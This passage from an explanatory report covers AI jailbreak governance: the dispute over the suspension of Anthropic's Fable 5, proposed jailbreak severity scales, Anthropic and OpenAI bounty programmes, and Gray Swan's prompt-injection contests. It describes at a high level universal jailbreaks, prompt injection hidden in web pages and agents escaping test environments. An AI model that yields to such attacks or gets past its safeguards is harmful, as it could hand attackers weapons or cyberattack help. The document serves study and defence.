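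The government gave its reasons mostly through officials and advisers. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, who wrote that a credible partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks added that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

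Other officials described a series of tense calls. One told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported another concern, that China might get access to Mythos and copy it.

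Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic argued that nobody could release a new frontier model if the same standard applied to every company. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so under a statute and through a transparent process based on technical facts.

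Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested its claim about other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had reached only the "safety margin", which consists of requests that are probably harmless but that Anthropic blocks as a precaution.

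These results are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little that was new. But they come from Anthropic, whose model was at stake, and its post doesn't state how many attempts the other models had or how much guidance they received. Searching a large program for an unknown weakness is harder for a model than finding one after somebody points it to the right file. Still, CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* describes the capabilities in the report as less than cutting-edge "by all accounts".

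The government's case rested only partly on those answers. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled humans, and Fable 5 is the same model behind safeguards. According to CyberScoop, Amazon's report convinced officials that jailbreaks exposing those abilities were close. On this view, a harmless answer can still be alarming if it reveals a gap that dangerous answers could also get through. Anthropic replied that this gap led only into the safety margin. Settling the matter would have required trying the same technique on much harder targets to see whether the safeguards held. Anthropic reported that the technique exposed no Mythos-level abilities, but outsiders had to take its word for that.

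The two sides reached an agreement after Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June, lifted the controls on 30 June and let Fable 5 return on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but saw the episode as an example of the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

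### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Anthropic concluded that companies and governments need a common way to grade jailbreaks. In July 2026, it published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The five levels are CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

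The grader scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners, public exploit kits or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
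| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public, or nearly as easy to find |

Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows how to attack computers, while ease of weaponisation depends on how skilled the attacker must be at using language models. If a jailbreak produces many exploits but only an expert can pick out the few that work, its capability gain is lower because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

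If capability gain is zero, the grader stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, even if it is public, works on hundreds of tasks and never fails. Otherwise, the grader adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level.

Judgement can raise that level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise it: a single output that is very dangerous by itself, such as an unknown critical vulnerability in widely used software; a jailbreak with no foreseeable fix; and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with another open finding. This rule stops a manager from lowering a CJS-3 to a CJS-1 when the fix turns out to be expensive, though someone could still score the axes too low at the start.

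Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, an old way of attacking databases, is rated CJS-0 when the model only repeats what common tutorials contain.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how the score for the same finding can change over time as other tools improve. Log4Shell was a critical vulnerability in Log4j, a small program that thousands of Java applications use to keep logs, and it became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a way into a huge number of servers that was unknown to anyone else. The capability gain would have been high and the jailbreak severe. If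 a jailbreak made a present-day model find the same vulnerability, the capability gain would be zero because every scanner already detects it, so the scoring would stop and the jailbreak would be CJS-0.

By the same reasoning, the Amazon report would score zero or close to it on capability gain if Anthropic is right that weaker models could produce everything in it. At zero, the finding that led the government to shut down Fable 5 would be graded informational. Officials who feared what the technique might expose next would have had to argue for a higher score, but the draft offers little basis for one, because capability gain measures what a successful jailbreak provides, not what it suggests about the safeguards.

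Because of the discoverability axis, a jailbreak posted on social media scores higher than the same jailbreak reported privately and shared with nobody else. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, because a public jailbreak needs a faster response. But if companies give little attention to low scores, researchers who report privately will wait longest. Triagers could avoid this by also working out what the severity level would be if the technique leaked, and planning the fix around that level.

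Anthropic intends to match its response to the severity score. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid, it promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

The scale covers only cyberattacks, so it has no level for the researcher's chemical weapons jailbreak. A developer could use the same axes and measure capability gain against textbooks and search engines, but the tests would be harder. Anthropic could check its claim about Amazon's findings by running eight models on the same code, whereas nobody can safely make nerve agent from a jailbroken model's recipe and from published ones to test whether the model's is better.

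### Companies as their own graders

The obvious objection to the scale is that the companies writing it also make the models it scores. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares this with software vendors that maintain their own systems for scoring vulnerabilities. Some do, but most of the industry uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each vulnerability from 0 to 10. The article favors handing the jailbreak scale to an industry body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards and has a draft scoring system for AI flaws. The article's author is a founding member of that OWASP project, so he has a stake in who maintains the scale, but his objection holds whichever body takes over.

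Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* is also wary of Anthropic's ambitions, but agrees with the company that Amazon's jailbreak was minor at most. A low severity score can be correct even when the company has an interest in it, but outsiders can't easily tell when it is, because the capability gain depends on the exact outputs, which the company has good reasons not to publish.

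A second grader with access to the evidence would help. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process that takes in jailbreak reports, reproduces each attack and its variants, tries it on other companies' models and assesses the risk. The government would grade jailbreaks on four axes of its own:

- universality: whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one field or across several fields
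- depth: whether it works for one exchange, a long conversation or an agent carrying out an extended task
- unlocks: how dangerous the resulting content is, including whether people could get it elsewhere
- diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that lasts through days of autonomous work is much more valuable to an attacker than one that gets a single answer, and Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for it. CNAS, citing the Fable 5 model card, notes that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. Anthropic nevertheless stated on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true if the Institute's jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal, but read alone, they give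 very different impressions of how strong the safeguards were.

Government graders have interests too. In June, the government both judged the jailbreak dangerous and had the power to shut the model down, and it gave Anthropic few details. It would be better for the developer and the outside grader to score the same evidence separately, then publish both severity levels and the axis on which they disagree.

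In FAR.AI's ranking, 1,500 attacks on each model produced 448 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and 249 of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This independently supports Anthropic's claim that its safeguards are strong, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would grade a jailbreak fairly. The search was also limited to known techniques, so it can't rule out jailbreaks that use new ones.

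### Published and secret rubrics

A reporter can only contest a grade if she knows how the grader reached it. Anthropic published its draft and asked for criticism. The White House doesn't plan to release its framework for judging the cyber risks of frontier models, although it has discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that AI safety advocates object to this, and points out that regulators don't use secret tests for new medicines or cars. But the column argues that the government has little worth hiding yet, and that early knowledge of offensive capabilities may be worth keeping private.

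A grader may have good reason to keep part of a rubric secret. A detailed answer key for a weapons jailbreak would list what a correct recipe contains. A researcher who knew which phrases earned points could also write a prompt to produce them without getting any real help from the model. The grader can avoid both problems by publishing only the axes, the weights and the cut-off points.

0DIN, a bounty programme that buys jailbreaks, already publishes its scoring formula in *Jailbreak Evaluation*. Scores run from 0 to 10, with 40% of the weight on how many vendors and models a jailbreak affects, 30% on how well it adapts to other subjects and 30% on how dangerous the outputs are. A technique that works on five companies' models therefore gains points from 0DIN, whereas the breadth axis in Anthropic's draft counts only the tasks and targets it works on. 0DIN's approach suits a buyer that reports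 flaws to many vendors, while Anthropic's suits one company deciding what to fix first. Assessing a universal jailbreak that affects the whole industry requires both kinds of information.

### A baseline that keeps moving

A moving baseline seems sensible for Log4Shell, because there is little urgency in stopping a model from finding a vulnerability that every scanner finds. But the baseline includes other AI models, which are also getting more dangerous.

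Suppose five models come out one after another, and each cuts the time an attacker needs for a break-in by a fifth compared with the one before. A jailbreak of any of them offers only a modest gain over what was already available, so every grader could score correctly without reporting anything alarming. Yet after the fifth model, the attacker needs only about a third of the original time.

Weak safeguards on one company's model can also lower the severity score of a jailbreak on another's. FAR.AI found a working universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for about $58. If graders treat anything a jailbroken Grok can do as already available, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a better-protected model scores close to zero. The company behind that model then has less reason to fix the jailbreak, as does every other company that follows the same rule. Anthropic includes "widely available tools",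 such as weaker models, in the baseline, but doesn't specify whether this means models with working safeguards or jailbroken ones. The choice could change a score by several levels.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has since made a similar proposal that keeps the moving baseline. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes version 1.0 of the Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework. It is open for comments until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then. The framework also has four axes, each scored from 0 to 3, and covers only cyberattacks. Capability gain again limits the final rating. A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if it makes the model about as capable as it would be without safeguards.

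The Forum stresses that a jailbreak graded zero can still be harmful, and that companies should deal with it through their ordinary usage policies and security practices. This clarification helps, but in the Forum's example of a jailbreak with little gain, attackers could already buy the same service on the black market or get it from models with fewer safeguards. Measuring gain this way comes close to accepting the model with the weakest safeguards on the market as the standard.

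A moving baseline is useful for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, since fixing one that gives attackers nothing new does little good, but it is the wrong way to judge whether AI models are becoming more dangerous overall. A grader could serve both purposes by recording the date and the comparison tools, and by keeping a second score against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2026. The gap between the two scores would widen as models improved, showing how much added danger the moving baseline leaves out.

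Even a good severity score leaves out where the model is deployed. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak poses a different risk in a customer service chatbot than in an agent that can change a company's live systems. Software security had the same problem with CVSS. American federal agencies long set repair deadlines by severity score, though many severe vulnerabilities were never exploited. CISA has now replaced that approach with one that also considers whether attackers are using a vulnerability and whether the affected system is exposed. A model's developer can't know every customer's setup, so companies that build products on the model will have to judge that part of the risk themselves.

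### Reports written by machines

All this work depends on someone having time to read the reports, which the spread of AI-written reports has made less certain in software. The open-source project behind curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, ended its bug bounty in January 2026. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that fewer than one in twenty reports in 2025 had described a real vulnerability. GitHub has also changed its bounty programme in response to the growing workload, and in October 2026 Google paused its rewards for flaws in open-source software.

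These cases concern software bugs. Jailbreak reports are easier to check in some ways and harder in others. The developer of a hosted model can check many of them automatically. A script can run the reported prompt 30 times and calculate the interval before anyone opens the message, whereas curl's maintainers had to read the code to find out that a confidently worded report was nonsense. The developer could leave jailbreak reports until last if they don't include a prompt that the script can run.

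Automated jailbreak reports, on the other hand, may well be true. FAR.AI's random search, with no human guidance, found 63 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and 18 of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone with a few thousand dollars could do the same and send the developer hundreds of working attacks. Most would probably be variations on a few techniques, so the triager would mainly have to group them, which the developer can't do reliably until it has a fix. Someone would also have to judge the harm, because a script can't be used to test whether a chemical recipe would work.

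Developers can ask for one report per technique, listing all its variations, and can review reports from people with a good record first. They should still reserve some review time for newcomers, because the researcher with the chemical weapons jailbreak may never have reported anything before. Ending payments, as curl did, removes the main reason to send worthless reports, but it also removes a reason for skilled people to spend weeks looking for a serious flaw.

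## Bounty programmes that pay for jailbreaks

Jailbreak bounties are meant to get skilled people to spend weeks on a search that will probably fail. Anthropic and OpenAI each run one. The largest reward rose from $15,000 in August 2024 to $50,000 in July 2026, but both companies have meanwhile narrowed their paid programmes to biological threats. A chemical weapons jailbreak would therefore have fitted the terms better in 2025 than it does now.

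### From application to payment

Researchers apply by describing their experience. OpenAI also asked for a 150-word plan in its 2025 rounds. Under both companies' current terms, successful applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal what they find, and then join a private platform.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives participants free access to a test version of its most advanced model, with the same classifiers that protect the public model. They may use it only for authorised testing. This gives them clearer permission than Anthropic's public disclosure policy, which excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic also uses the programme to test whether its monitoring detects attacks, so even failed attempts are useful.

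The company then gives her a fixed list of harmful questions that the model should refuse to answer. To earn the full reward, she must find one technique that gets detailed answers to all of them. OpenAI requires the technique to work from a clean chat, with no earlier messages. Since its GPT-5 round in September 2025, it has also required that the attack not set off its moderation system, presumably because an attacker who is flagged may lose the account before getting every answer.

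Bounty programmes have to decide whether the answers a jailbreak produces are detailed enough to count. Anthropic automated this step for a public challenge in February 2025, using Claude to judge whether each participant's output shared enough detail with the output of an internal model that had no safeguards. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% on one question, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Most participants ran it again. Anthropic later regraded the work of two people stuck on the last question, and found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result on a second run.

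In its current programme, Anthropic scores the answers for detail and accuracy against an internal rubric and pays on a sliding scale.

### Why single bad answers earn nothing

Companies require bounty submissions to be universal jailbreaks partly because these keep working through all the steps of making a weapon. Attackers can also reuse a broad technique on many targets, as Anthropic points out in its draft severity scale for cyberattacks.

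Like Google, developers that pay for jailbreaks don't want to pay for every bad answer a model gives. When Anthropic announced its programme in 2024, its head of global affairs, Michael Sellitto, said people broadly recognised that all deployed models were "jailbreakable to some extent", and one more bad answer would only confirm this. Anthropic wouldn't accept a report that a model had revealed credit card information once, in circumstances nobody can repeat, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*.

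A fixed list of questions also makes claims easier to compare. Reviewers may disagree about how alarming a single answer is, but they can count how many of ten questions a technique gets the model to answer.

The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic required a single jailbreak to work on every question. He thought one that worked on only some of them would still reveal concerning gaps. He has a point, since someone who wants to make one poison only needs a jailbreak that works for that poison. Now OpenAI may give smaller awards for partial wins, and Anthropic's sliding scale allows it to pay less for less complete answers. But neither company publishes how much it pays for partial results, so researchers can't count on being paid for one.

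### Anthropic's programme since 2024

Anthropic ran a small, invitation-only bounty programme for safety problems in its released models before August 2024. Axios reported in August 2024 that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. Axios overlooked Anthropic's programme, but its description of the industry was otherwise fair.

Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* describes the new programme, in which participants tested safeguards Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in high-risk fields such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants again needed an invitation, which anyone with relevant experience could apply for. Anthropic said it wanted to refine its procedures and give participants prompt feedback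 before admitting more people.

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum to $25,000 for a short round that tested new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This round covered the same four kinds of weapon but not cyberattacks. It ended on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new round on Claude Opus 4. It also opened its public form, intended for reports of biological jailbreaks that people had come across on social media or forums.

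Anthropic's terms of March 2026 offer up to $35,000 and set no closing date, but they cover only biological threats. The reward has more than doubled since the earlier terms and the scope has narrowed, probably because Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, the stricter safeguards on its more capable models, focus on biology. If the chemical weapons jailbreak is universal, it may also get the model to answer Anthropic's biology questions. The researcher could apply to test it on them, but she would have to sign the NDA first.

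When Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 in July 2026, it promised a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model (Quartz, 2026). It invited security researchers to submit their findings but did not mention a reward or an application process. It also published a detailed list of what the classifiers should block, which helps researchers judge whether they have found a jailbreak. A safeguard has failed if Fable 5 writes ransomware or develops an exploit, but the model may be working as intended if it finds a vulnerability that other models can easily find. Getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, doesn't count because Anthropic publishes those itself.

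Anthropic doesn't seem to have started another jailbreak bounty since then. Its *Security* news page lists three posts from August to early December 2026, and none is about a bounty. The company could still have changed the terms on its help pages without announcing it.

### OpenAI's change of course

OpenAI opened its security bounty in 2023 with jailbreaks out of scope and started paying for them two years later. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic had a bounty for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI had offered safety researchers early access to new models in December 2024 but had announced no payments.

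On 17 July, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks, to answer ten questions about biological and chemical threats. The first team to get all ten answers using several different prompts would receive $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same two rewards in September.

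OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened in April with a shorter list of five questions, all about biology, and no $10,000 prize. It covered GPT-5.5 only in OpenAI's coding application, Codex Desktop, so a researcher who found a jailbreak in ordinary ChatGPT had to get it working in Codex Desktop.

On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned this round into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July. OpenAI said the programme would cover its frontier models from GPT-5.6 onward. It also said it would tell participants when the scope changed, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the programme now covers GPT-6 Astra, released in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for that model mentions outside jailbreak testing and retests of earlier jailbreaks, but gives no bounty results.

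OpenAI's separate public Safety Bug Bounty opened in March 2026. It mainly pays for prompt injections and other flaws in agents, including agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. For example, it could reward a researcher for showing that an agent can carry out forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale. It also covers outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and ways to get round account bans.

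OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public programme but will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to "user harm" and have a specific remedy. A jailbreak that produces weapons advice would meet these criteria poorly even if it were not excluded, because the people in danger are mostly not users and the remedy may be months of retraining.

| Programme | Model | Harm | Entry | Reward | Confidentiality |
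|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Unreleased safeguards, tested on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks | Invitation or application | Up to $15,000 | Not stated in the announcement |
| Anthropic public challenge, February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers | Chemical weapons | Anyone | $20,000 for one universal technique, $10,000 for any full set of answers | Anthropic's disclosure policy |
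| Anthropic, May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with unreleased classifiers | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Invitation or application | Up to $25,000 | Not stated in the announcement |
| Anthropic, March 2026 terms | Its most advanced model | Biological threats | Application | Up to $35,000 | NDA |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Cyberattacks | HackerOne; no application mentioned | None announced | Not stated in the announcement |
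| OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biological and chemical threats | Invitation or application | $25,000, or $10,000 with several prompts | NDA |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | GPT-5 | Biological and chemical threats | Invitation or application | $25,000, or $10,000 with several prompts | NDA |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | Biological threats | Invitation or application | $25,000, then $50,000 from July | NDA |
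| OpenAI, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 onward | Biological threats | Application | $50,000 | NDA |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | OpenAI's products | Hijacked agents, leaks and account abuse; no jailbreaks | Public | From $250 | Not stated in the announcement |

### Two rounds with published results

Anthropic has published figures for two of its bounty rounds. In the 2024 round, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype of its classifiers. Nobody found one technique that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions.

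Anthropic then improved the prototype and invited the public to attack the new version from 3 to 10 February 2025. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, which participants had to pass in order. The published figures are 339 participants, about 3,700 hours of work and more than 300,000 chats. All 339 passed the first question, so the total may leave out people who tried it and failed.

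Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four entrants, one of them a two-person team, did so in the last two days. One used a universal jailbreak. Another used a technique that Anthropic called borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions and the participant had to supply parts of the answer to the last one. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

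Anthropic offered no money at first. On the third day, it announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass every question and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It later paid the other two successful entrants too, bringing the total to $55,000. All four successes came after the announcement, but participants had also had more time to practise by then, so the timing doesn't show that the money led to the successes.

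Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate suspicious accounts and block a new technique. In other ways, a real attack would be easier, because a criminal group can keep trying for longer than a week and may need the answer to only one question.

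OpenAI has been much less open about its results. When it announced the later biology rounds, it didn't disclose how many people took part in or won the earlier ones, or how much it paid. It doubled the reward in July 2026 without explaining why. Perhaps nobody had won and OpenAI wanted people to search harder, or it wanted to compete with Anthropic for the same small group of people.

### What a round without a winner shows

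If nobody wins a bounty, the company learns that its safeguards withstood the effort the participants put in. Simple statistics can give a rough idea of how strong that evidence is.

None of the 183 participants in the 2024 bounty found a universal jailbreak. If each had the same independent chance of finding one, the 95% upper limit on that chance is about 3/*n* for *n* participants, or 1.6% here. At that limit, as many as 16 in a thousand people of similar skill might succeed with a similar effort.

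Hours measure effort better than the number of people does. The 2025 challenge produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If successes arrive at random at a constant rate *r*, the chance of none in *t* hours is e^(−*rt*). At the 2025 rate, 3,000 hours would have produced no winner 44% of the time. The lack of a winner in 2024 is therefore weak evidence that the prototype was stronger than the version a participant broke in 2025, though it may well have been.

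This calculation is rough because the two rounds had different questions and different versions of the safeguards, and the 2025 grader gave quicker feedback. People also learn as they go, so successes don't arrive at a constant rate. All four successes came at the end of the 2025 challenge, so the same safeguards would have had a perfect record if it had stopped two days earlier.

A model can also withstand jailbreak attempts by refusing too many harmless requests, so a bounty result is much more informative when the company publishes the refusal rate with it. Anthropic's 2024 prototype blocked so many harmless questions, and needed so much computing power, that the company considered it impractical to deploy. In an automated test of the improved version, 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them, while refusals of ordinary requests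 rose by only 0.38 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on a later version of the system, reports that this version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. That is a good result for a usable system. But at the 2025 rate of success, 1,700 hours of testing would produce no winner 63% of the time, so the test needed to run longer to show that the new version was harder to break.

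A company can learn more from a bounty round that someone wins, because it discovers at least one technique that works and can then fix the weakness and test the next version against that technique. A round without a winner also produces a record of failed attempts, some of which may have come close, but the public usually learns only that nobody won.

### Contests and buyers outside the developers

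Gray Swan, a company in Pittsburgh that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has run public contests since September 2024 on a platform called the Arena. In the first, participants broke some open models from Chinese laboratories within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled participants could usually break them within about a day.

Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company redesigned the Arena in October 2026 and opened its largest contest yet, with $300,000 in prizes. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the AI company Reflection AI sponsored it, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November. The contest was about prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, because participants hid instructions in material that an AI agent would come across during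 a task, such as a web page or forum post.

An outside organiser can test several companies' models under the same rules, which no developer does in its own bounty. But Gray Swan is only partly independent, because developers are its customers and pay for the prizes. The UK's AI Security Institute, which helped judge an earlier Gray Swan contest, has no such commercial tie.

Agents also make contests riskier to run. Gray Swan puts them in simulated environments, has outsiders check whether an agent can escape, and monitors what the agents do. A person must control each agent, and Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves. It offers the public only models with safeguards. In private contests for developers, it sometimes uses models without them, and those participants are vetted and sign NDAs.

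0DIN, the bounty programme that buys jailbreaks for many companies' models, has the backing of Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. It pays for the single bad answers that developers turn down. CyberSecTools' *0DIN AI Bug Bounty*, an entry in a directory of security products, gives four levels of reward:

- $500 for a single unsafe answer or a way round a refusal
- $2,500 for attacks that take several exchanges or work on several models
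- $5,000 for flaws such as leaks of training data or misuse of an agent's tools
- $15,000 for the most severe, such as running code on someone else's system or chaining several jailbreaks together

0DIN has more than 2,300 participants and pays them before it makes anything public. It can afford to pay for reports of small flaws because it turns them into tests and detection tools, which it sells to other companies. Another example is less useful to a developer that already knows its model sometimes gives bad answers.

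A large collection of old jailbreaks can also show how well newer models resist them. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 jailbreaks known to 0DIN worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8, and 11 on Fable 5 on the day Anthropic released it. 0DIN expected to find more that worked on Fable 5, because the model's suspension cut testing short. This is consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, since 0DIN buys much narrower ones. The fall from 130 to 11 suggests that Anthropic got better at blocking known techniques, but it is weaker evidence about new ones. 0DIN also has a commercial interest in showing that some old jailbreaks still work.

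### Are the rewards too low?

OpenAI raised its rewards for ordinary security vulnerabilities in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, a critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn a base reward of up to $30,000. For an exceptional one, the base reward can reach $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. The $50,000 reward for a universal jailbreak is more than the usual base reward for a critical vulnerability but less than a third of the exceptional maximum.

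The bigger difference is how reliably the two programmes pay. In the security programme, someone who looks for a critical vulnerability but finds a moderate one still earns a reward from a set range. OpenAI also gives bonuses for clear reports and loyalty, and it topped up awards from the 30 days before the change. In the biology programme, OpenAI decides whether to pay someone who gets answers to only four of the five questions, and how much.

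The 2025 challenge gives a rough idea of what the work pays. Anthropic paid $55,000 for about 3,700 hours, or $15 an hour across all participants. If finding one universal jailbreak still took about that many hours, Anthropic's current maximum reward would work out at less than $10 an hour and OpenAI's at about $14. These averages include many beginners, so an expert could expect to earn much more. Some people also take part for the reputation or because they enjoy it, but a security professional who needs a dependable income would do better to look for ordinary vulnerabilities.

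Generous rewards make sense only if the safeguards are already strong. FAR.AI used automated attacks to find 448 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, which would cost xAI $15.7 million at $35,000 each. Paying only for new techniques would cut the bill a great deal, but xAI would still pay for flaws it could find itself for about $58 each. It should run the known attacks first and pay outsiders for what remains. The companies with the weakest safeguards therefore have the most to lose by opening a bounty.

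*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that OpenAI may be paying very little. It counts only six rewards since July 2025 and an average payout of $250, the minimum, over the latest three months. These figures come from the public Safety Bug Bounty, which excludes jailbreaks, so they cannot be used to estimate what OpenAI pays for a universal jailbreak.

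The start date the post gives for the programme, July 2025, is also doubtful. OpenAI announced its ChatGPT agent bounty that month but launched the public programme on 25 March 2026. The post describes the GPT-5.5 round as open, so it dates from about May 2026. Unless the public programme ran privately before its launch, OpenAI had made the six awards in about two months, not ten. The post says strong safeguards are the most likely explanation for the low payouts, but that OpenAI may also be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts or why.

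### Who gets in and who decides

The best argument for vetting participants is that a bounty's grading could show a would-be poisoner whether a jailbroken model's instructions are correct. Without that feedback, they would have to test the instructions themselves, which is slow and dangerous. The list of questions is also sensitive, because it indicates which knowledge the company considers most useful for a weapon. Vetting limits access to both the feedback and the questions, although it can't stop a rejected applicant from attacking the public version of the model.

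In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone use a grader in a one-week exercise that tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with questions about chemical weapons. The same offer on a much more capable model would be riskier, so it is reasonable that both companies now keep their weapons programmes private.

Experience does not reliably predict who will find a jailbreak. The top performer on Gray Swan's original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, who might have struggled to get into a programme that required a record in security or biology. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could probably become fairly competent without years of practice. He also said that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. About 15,000 people had joined the Arena's online community,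 and keeping them interested has taken a lot of effort.

Gray Swan addresses this by letting newcomers practise on beginner challenges, earn certificates and, if they do well, join paid or private testing work. The forum post proposes a similar step for developers' own programmes, a trial environment with no sensitive information where applicants without credentials could show how they approach a problem. Either would let a company judge people by their results before giving them the weapons questions. Anthropic could also invite people who do well in open contests, since it identified four successful entrants in a week through its own 2025 challenge.

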